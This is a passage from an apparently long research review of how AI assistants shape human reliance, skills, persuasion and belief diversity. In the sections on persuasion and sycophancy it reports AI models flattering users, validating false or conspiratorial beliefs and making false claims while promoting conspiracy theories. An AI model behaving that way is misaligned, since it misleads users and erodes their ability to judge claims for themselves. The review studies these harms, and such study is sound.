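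Counting clicks on citations, however, misses the checking people do on pages they find themselves. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with a chatbot while software recorded the pages they visited. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened came from the chatbot's links. For Ben, a page he finds himself may be a better check on the painkiller answer than one the assistant picked to support it.

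People report more checking than the logs suggest. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Since 9% of respondents in those countries used chatbots for news, that is nearly half of the users. News readers may be more careful than the average searcher, but people also tend to overstate habits they think they should have.

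### How often do people accept a wrong answer?

Not opening a link does harm only if the answer is wrong and the reader believes it. Researchers can plant errors in answers to measure how often readers believe them.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. Participants with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their scores, but the assistant's wrong answers still lowered their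 accuracy.

If those two effects stay the same however reliable the assistant is, it raises average accuracy whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time ($25q > 15(1-q)$). Today's assistants are far better than that on such puzzles, so most people would gain from using one, including those who rely on it too much. They would do worse only when the assistant errs and they could have got the answer themselves.

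The experiment is also evidence against the 2021 suggestion that people might distrust a poor model so much that it would cause fewer false beliefs per answer than a very accurate one. People were far less suspicious than that of an assistant that often failed, at least in a single session.

Access to the assistant made participants more confident, even after wrong answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had predicted something similar on theoretical grounds. They call it "Epistemia", a condition in which people feel they know something without having judged it for themselves.

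### Do explanations, citations and expressions of doubt help?

A fluent explanation can make a mistake more convincing, even though explanations should help people spot mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people who answered factual questions with an assistant's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the assistant's answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) also found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra text did not improve accuracy.

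Sources had a better effect in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, which suggests that citations can protect people from being misled.

Citations can reassure people who don't read them. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people chatbot answers with no citations, relevant citations or random ones. Even random citations raised trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

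The two findings are compatible because Ding and colleagues asked about trust, while Kim, Vaughan and colleagues looked at whether people accepted errors. People can use a source to catch an error only if they compare it with the answer. Where people click as rarely as they do on AI Overviews, citations probably reassure them more than they help them catch errors. This is especially worrying because real citations often don't support the sentences they follow.

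An AI system can also reduce overreliance by expressing doubt, depending on the wording. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been chance. The first-person wording seems to have helped by making people less willing to accept wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

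Expressing doubt, like abstaining, helps only if the assistant does it mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, Ben may start ignoring its warnings, including the correct one about ibuprofen.

### Does relying on an assistant weaken people's skills?

The best-known evidence on critical thinking is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey in which 319 knowledge workers who use AI described 936 occasions on which they had used it. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. They also said their work had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from writing to combining and supervising the AI's output.

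The survey measured what people said about their effort on particular tasks and never tested their ability, so it can't show that AI makes people worse at thinking, as many news reports concluded. Someone who uses a calculator for a restaurant bill thinks less about the arithmetic but may be just as good at it afterward. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if people trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought.

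To measure skill, researchers have to test people without the assistant. Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat program, a second with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only their books and notes.

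| | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chat did better while they had it and worse once they lost it, and they didn't realise that they had learned less. A survey of these students would therefore have missed the harm. The tutoring version avoided this harm. It withheld answers, but teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from withholding answers.

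Adults learning a new skill show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The people in the AI group who did well tended to ask the assistant about concepts or request explanations along with code, while many low scorers had it do the work for them. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may just have been more curious.

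In experiments with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that after about ten minutes of AI help, people did worse on problems without it and gave up sooner. Ten minutes is too short to erase an existing skill, so the result looks more like a drop in effort, which might disappear by the next morning.

There is much less evidence of lasting damage. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays over several months. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions while they wrote, and most could not quote from an essay they had just finished. But only 18 people returned for the last session, and lower brain activity during an easier task doesn't show lost ability.

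Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so the study concerns the loss of an existing skill rather than a failure to learn a new one. However, it compared different patients at different times, and the AI marked suspicious areas on a video instead of answering questions. The study is a reason to take the worry about losing skills seriously, but it can't show how years of using a chatbot affect someone's judgement.

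### When assistants improve understanding

In other experiments, people learned more with AI. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught physics classes at Harvard University. The 194 students used the tutor at home for one topic and attended class for another. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor was instructed to guide students one step at a time, and the teachers had written the solutions in advance.

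De Simone and colleagues studied an after-school programme in Nigeria where students used an AI assistant with a teacher's guidance. After six weeks, students invited to join scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the others on a combined test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The others had no after-school lessons, though, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

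The result seems to depend on whether the learner still does the step that the test will later require. A student given a hint, unlike one given the solution, still has to finish the problem. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument about thinking in general. People have always passed some mental work to tools such as writing and calculators, and they often used the freed effort for something harder. Gutoreva and colleagues see the danger as "unstructured delegation", in which people also hand over evaluating a claim and nothing replaces that evaluation.

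This also means that losing a skill isn't always worth preventing. Ben doesn't need to learn pharmacology, and a developer may never need the programming library again. But Ben does need to be able to tell when an answer deserves his trust. The learning experiments tested mathematics, programming and physics, so they offer only indirect evidence of this ability.

### Belief offloading

Skill tests also can't settle when deference becomes a loss of autonomy. Someone can keep every skill and never use it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, propose an account of where the line lies. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the mind to save mental effort, such as storing a phone number in a phone. Belief offloading, as they define it, means relying on an outside system to form, maintain or revise a belief. They set three conditions:

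1. **Uptake.** The person adopts the belief at least partly because of the AI's output.
2. **Formation.** They reason from the belief or act on it.
3. **Integration.** The belief lasts and goes on guiding what they think and do.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an AI system where to buy groceries. The system suggests Waitrose, a fairly expensive supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with its "posh" customers, although a cheaper shop would have suited the newcomer's own values better. In a second case, the user asks for good prices and quality, the system explains the trade-off between two shops, and the user chooses. The researchers count only the first case as belief offloading.

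The three conditions alone don't separate good deference from bad. If Ben learns from an assistant that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, stops taking the ibuprofen and remembers the warning for years, he meets all three. So does anyone who learns a fact from a good teacher. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system generates or frames a claim instead of passing on a belief held elsewhere, but a doctor who weighs several studies for a patient does much the same.

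Their distinction between delegation and offloading is more useful. In delegation, a person has the AI do the research but still decides what to believe. In offloading, the AI also takes over the justification for the belief or the rule for revising it. This fits Hardwig's point that depending on experts is often rational, because Ben can delegate the pharmacology and still decide whom to trust. He would be offloading if he would drop the belief only when the assistant told him to, whatever Ana or the leaflet said.

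Offloading one judgment to an AI system can also affect many other beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues describe someone who lets an AI system decide which news sources are reliable and then believes whatever those sources report. Some people may already be taking that first step. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of those who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess a source's reliability. This may help readers who compare the chatbot's answer with other evidence, but readers who don't are letting the chatbot decide which sources to trust.

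The account is theoretical, and Guingrich and colleagues offer no data on how common belief offloading is. Researchers could test for it by giving one group a false answer from an assistant and another group the same answer from a web page, then showing both a correction from a good independent source a week later. People who had only delegated the research to the assistant should change their minds about as readily as the web page group. Anyone who kept believing the false answer until the assistant corrected itself would have given up some autonomy, even if they could still pass every test of reasoning.

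## Do assistants change what people believe?

To find out whether assistants change beliefs that people care about, researchers ask participants how strongly they agree with a statement before and after they talk to a model. A control group usually chats about something unrelated, which shows how much answers drift without persuasion.

### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, people who had talked to the most advanced models scored about 9 to 12 points higher than the control group on a 100-point scale of agreement with the position.

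Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Sceptics had compared AI propaganda to political adverts to argue that it would achieve little, and this result weakens that comparison.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what made the difference.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 |
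| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in the original training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Personalisation had the smallest effect, although many people had feared it most. Most of the successful methods made the model state more checkable claims. Training a model to persuade also takes few resources. The researchers had a second model predict which of at least 12 replies would persuade best, and this raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o.

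Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model asked for many facts runs out of reliable ones, as seems to happen in long biographies.

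*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in a later set of experiments. The AI beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. People also gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to the AI than after talking to professional fundraisers.

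When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The share of claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had lied (0.05).

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, while the control group chatted with it about topics such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. A fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128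 claims made by the model and rated 127 true and one misleading.

These exact figures need some caution. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, explains that the paper's authors applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The authors released a corrected dataset in September 2026, with 748 and 1,346 participants. Its summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

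Other experiments support the main finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that the method also works on emerging theories.

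How long the effects lasted varied widely.

| Belief | Time since conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Political views (2025 experiments) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Political views (2026 experiments) | 5–10 months | About 14% |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | No significant decline |

In the 2026 political experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect disappeared. Conspiracy beliefs may have changed more durably because the model answered the evidence each person had given for them. A view on taxes or immigration has many sources, and the news keeps influencing it. But no experiment tested this explanation, and the studies also differed in their samples and questions.

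### Does the truth have an advantage?

AI might be better at arguing for true conclusions, because there is more good evidence for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The table shows three experiments with GPT-4o.

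| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, with permission to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. Adding the instruction cut the misleading effect by well over half, partly because the model sometimes refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. The instruction left debunking almost unchanged.

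Accurate claims could still mislead. When the standard model argued for the theory, it raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. The model could select suggestive facts and omit the context that explained them, and checking each claim individually would not catch this.

In a fourth experiment, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but not all capable models resist it by default.

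When a model corrected its false claims right after the conversation, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to the newer models. Debunking the theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while promoting it had little effect on sharing. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

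### Influence without an argument

An assistant can shift opinions without openly arguing for anything. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to favour one side. These participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their own opinions in a survey afterwards. Most didn't notice the assistant was biased.

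In 2024 Nikhil Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people's searches were more one-sided when they used a conversational search tool than when they used an ordinary search engine. The searches became even more one-sided when the tool shared their opinion.

People in a debate know which side the other party is on and can look for counterarguments, but someone who accepts a sentence suggested by an assistant may later remember the thought as their own.

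### Why assistants agree with their users

DeepMind's 2024 report predicted that tailored answers would entrench people's views. The most likely mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Personalisation had a small effect in the political experiments, but those models used personal information to move people towards an assigned position. A sycophantic model supports the position the user already holds, so the small effect isn't evidence against the prediction.

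Training on people's ratings can produce sycophancy even if nobody wants it. Suppose a user is wrong about something, and raters score two answers, one that corrects the user and one that agrees. Every rater gives one point for agreement, and those who can check the facts also give two points for accuracy. If a share $c$ of the raters can check, the average scores are

$$\text{correction} = 2c, \qquad \text{agreement} = 1$$

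The correction wins only if more than half of the raters can check the facts. Few can on specialised questions, so training would reward agreement.

The numbers above are invented, but Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of the preference in 2023. When they analysed people's choices between pairs of answers, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. This kind of failure became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. OpenAI said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

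Sycophancy is much more common on personal matters than on plain facts, where models resist false claims fairly well. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a test in which users kept insisting on falsehoods, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed these claims in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. On personal matters, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did.

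In two experiments with 1,604 people, the same researchers compared sycophantic models with ones that didn't automatically take the user's side. Participants who got sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

Political opinions respond in a similar way. In three experiments with about 3,300 people, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but the one-sided selection of facts was what made their views more extreme. They also thought these chatbots were unbiased.

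### How true examples can entrench a false belief

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why even a perfectly logical person could be misled by examples chosen to fit their beliefs. Suppose a hidden rule determines which whole numbers from 1 to 100 are allowed. Ben suspects that only even numbers are allowed, but in fact all of them are. He gives the two possibilities equal odds and asks an assistant for examples of allowed numbers. The assistant picks numbers that fit his idea, such as 8, 34 and 62.

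If only even numbers were allowed, a random example would be any particular even number with probability 1/50. If all numbers were allowed, the probability would be 1/100. Each even example therefore doubles the odds in favour of Ben's idea. After five examples, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{1/50}{1/100}\right)^5 = 32 \text{ to } 1$$

Every example was correct, but Ben is now about 97% sure of a false rule because he treated the examples as a random sample. If the assistant had picked allowed numbers at random, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one of the five was odd, which would have refuted the rule.

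In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover a similar rule about numbers. Participants who used a GPT model with its ordinary behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average over the task. The effect was small, but it occurred without anyone telling the model to flatter users. Participants who instead saw random examples of the true rule discovered it about five times as often as those who used the ordinary model.

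### What happens in real conversations?

Experiments can't show how often such exchanges occur in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the risk that the user in each remaining conversation would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over important personal decisions. It rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

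Among the severe cases, potential for false beliefs was the most common, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In typical severe cases, Claude told users that everyday events proved a plot against them, using words like "CONFIRMED". Claude most often encouraged false beliefs by validating what users already believed, and it rarely invented claims outright. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief.

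Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The ratings are rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly marked just 0.03% of conversations as severe, about 40% of those it marked severe would be false alarms. On the other hand, the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed any harm that appeared later.

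In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where users had acted on Claude's advice or judgements and often regretted it. People can object to a harm they notice, but someone who has adopted a false belief usually thinks they have learned something.

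Training directly on such ratings would therefore be risky. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but choosing answers this way offers no protection against such replies.

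### When does persuasion undermine autonomy?

Changing someone's mind doesn't in itself violate their autonomy. The 2024 conspiracy experiments come close to persuasion that respects autonomy. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, gave their own reasons first, and got relevant and almost entirely accurate evidence in reply. Belief didn't fall significantly among the few who had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of experiments on people, though this group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

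But misleading conversations worked about as well, and participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. Someone who weighed the arguments conscientiously would meet Zagzebski's standard for self-government whether or not the conversation was misleading. Matheson's standard also requires good judgement about whom to rely on, and these participants had little basis for that judgement. Like Ben, they depended on whoever had set up the assistant.

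The corrections may have succeeded because people stayed responsive to evidence, which would be good news for their autonomy, or because people believed whatever the model told them last. Researchers could help settle this by giving people a false correction after an accurate conversation and seeing whether they resist it.

An assistant can damage autonomy more by agreeing with people than by persuading them. Suppose Ben says he has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble, so it must be safe with lisinopril, and the assistant tells him that he knows his own body. Ben is now surer of a false belief and less likely to ask Ana, who could have corrected it. An experiment that measured only changes of opinion would find no effect, because his opinion stayed the same.

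Sharma, McCain and colleagues count deference or a change of belief as disempowering only if the person ends up with inaccurate beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. This criterion covers Ben's false confidence, but not the case where the assistant is always right and he has no grounds for trusting it.

### Do the effects carry over to ordinary use?

The persuasion experiments probably overstate the effect of a single everyday conversation. Researchers paid people to take part and told the models to persuade them. Outside a survey, few people would spend nine minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot, and committed conspiracy theorists may never start a conversation with one that disagrees. People also hear opposing arguments from rival campaigns and friends. In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, which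 suggests that effects could weaken with experience, although people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

Repeated conversations could build a larger shift, even if the effect of each one fades. Suppose one conversation shifts a view by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month. With a similar conversation every month, the shift measured just after each one would level off at about 17 points ($10/(1-0.4)$). This may be an overestimate, because it assumes that later conversations are as persuasive as the first.

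The findings on sycophancy require less extrapolation to everyday use, because ordinary models already agree too readily and users seek out that agreement. The Claude study confirms that this happens outside the laboratory, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the assistant strengthened those users' beliefs. To measure that, researchers would have to give people more and less sycophantic versions of their everyday assistant for several months and track their beliefs.

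## Do assistants make people's beliefs more alike?

If millions of people ask the same few assistants, their views could become more alike. DeepMind's 2024 report predicted this, but it also predicted that personalised answers would make people's views diverge. Studies of the question measure four different things, of which only the last is belief.

| What may become alike | How researchers measure it | What this leaves open |
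|---|---|---|
| Models' outputs | Give many models the same open-ended request and compare the answers | Whether anyone reads them |
| Users' writing | Compare texts that people wrote with and without AI help | Whether the writers' opinions changed too |
| Information people see | Compare the topics, sources and viewpoints in the answers people get | Whether they accept it |
| Beliefs | Ask people's opinions before and after using AI, and compare the spread with a control group's | Whether the shared belief is true |

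Researchers usually compare texts by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate a similarity score, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

For beliefs, the average and the spread can behave differently. If a conversation raises everyone's support for a tax by 10 points, the average rises but people differ as much as before. The spread shrinks when people move towards the same point. Suppose person $i$ starts at $x_i$, measured from the middle of the scale, and moves a share $w$ of the way towards the position $a_i$ that the assistant takes with them:

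$$x_i' = (1-w)\,x_i + w\,a_i$$

With $w = 0.2$, the standard deviation of opinions falls by 20% if the assistant takes the same position with everybody. It rises by 10% if the assistant takes each user's side but goes one and a half times as far from the middle as the user does. We can't tell which of these is happening from an experiment that reports only an average shift in opinion.

A loss of variety can hurt a group even when every member becomes more accurate. Suppose 21 councillors vote on whether a flood barrier will hold. Each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, so the majority is right about 97% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of one assistant that is right 90% of the time, each councillor becomes more accurate, but the council's accuracy drops to 90% because they all make the same mistakes. Real councillors' errors are rarely independent, so a real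 council would lose less accuracy.

### When a better shared tool gives worse results

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove a related result about hiring. Two firms rank the same candidates. Each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

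A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. One candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's evaluator. The algorithm does so 80% of the time, but when it fails, it ranks that candidate too low for either firm to hire. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

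| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of the 42% it had before. With separate evaluators, the second firm could pick up a candidate that the first had overlooked, but with a shared ranking it overlooks the same person. In this example, however, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm once it is right more than 84% of the time.

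The theorem requires two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however good the firms' own evaluators are, there is some algorithm more accurate than those evaluators that both firms would rationally choose and that would leave both worse off.

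This shows that harm is possible but not how large it is. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extend the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They prove that when firms choose their advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half the best achievable total. The proof assumes that any ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If a ranking can be badly biased, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

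The hiring model applies only partly to beliefs. Once one firm hires a candidate, no other firm can, but any number of people can hold the same true belief about ibuprofen. The model fits better where people gain from choosing differently, as when scientists divide up research topics.

### What if AI learns from people who learned from AI?

Feedback could make a small loss of variety grow. In Peterson (2024), *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, 25 simulated people choose between researching a subject fully and using an AI source that may be cheaper. A bell-shaped curve represents all knowledge, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. The AI source covers only the part within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve from the latest 100 samples. After nine generations, the estimate's distance from the true curve, on a scale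 from 0 to 1, was 0.09 if AI was no cheaper, 0.22 if it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it was half the price.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Cutting the curve at 0.75 standard deviations removes more than 40% of it. When the AI source covered everything within two standard deviations, it did little harm. Rare ideas become scarcer either way, but the loss keeps growing only if each new generation mistakes the narrowed public knowledge for the whole subject. People who quickly notice that neglected knowledge has become valuable also limit the damage.

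AI models sometimes leave out rare things. Peterson asked two small models to list twenty languages, 100 times each. Italian appeared 508 times and sign languages only once, although slightly more people use a sign language than speak Italian.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mechanism, in which people count the same evidence twice. Suppose Ben tells an assistant that ibuprofen has never affected his blood pressure. The company trains the next version on conversations like his, and that version tells him that users report no blood pressure trouble with ibuprofen. Ben takes this as independent confirmation, though it is partly based on what he said.

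In the model, one AI system and $N-1$ users estimate an unknown number. Users take their own measurements and don't talk to each other. The AI learns from their stated beliefs and reports back a combined estimate, which they treat as new evidence. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. The group becomes ever more confident in a wrong value if

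$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Below that threshold, beliefs converge on the truth. With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 for lock-in. If those weights stayed the same, lock-in would seem almost inevitable for a product with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the AI did the same and gave each user a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the condition would reduce to $\lambda_2 > 1$, meaning lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

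Two further models come from overlapping groups of economists. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person starts with one piece of evidence and then keeps averaging other people's views with the AI's. People here end up agreeing even without AI, so AI only changes whose evidence counts for more in the final consensus. If the AI updates quickly on current opinion, it amplifies the majority's influence, and no way of weighting its training data reliably improves on having no AI across different social networks.

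Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, are more concerned with the effort people put into working out their own problems, which also adds a little to what everyone knows. If AI solves the problems for them, that contribution stops, and shared knowledge may fall past the point of recovery. A summary from MIT's Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), describes a "sweet spot" of modest accuracy at which AI helps society, whereas very accurate AI harms it.

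The result holds only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique, notes that nobody has measured how large this response is. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't add to general knowledge. That assumption looks weaker as AI systems take on research. The critique does cite one partial sign of the predicted effect, a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

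An assistant's answers can influence its later answers even before a new model is trained. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article based on the list. If ChatGPT later retrieves the article, it gets its own answer back, apparently from an outside source. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't catch this, because a person wrote the article. Marchal and colleagues expect agents to rely on other agents, which could create more of these loops.

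Two simulations of these processes, neither involving human participants, produced different results. Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small language model play people who consulted an AI authority, and the copies' opinions converged on extreme positions. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran 448 trials of a simulated social network. The agents' wording became more alike, but their opinions generally did not. The difference may arise because Qiu and colleagues told their agents to consult the authority and update their beliefs.

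### Similar stories and similar models

In the best-known experiment on people's writing, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who could get story ideas from a model produced stories that readers rated as more creative but that were also more similar to each other. *Technohybridism* (2026) lists several related findings, including that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas that overlapped more, and that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. But most of these experiments covered a single session, and a writer can use a model's plot idea without changing any opinion.

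*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the main study of similarity in models' outputs, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

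A re-examination, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), argues that these scores are hard to interpret without a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their reference point, and any two answers to the same request will look similar next to those. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

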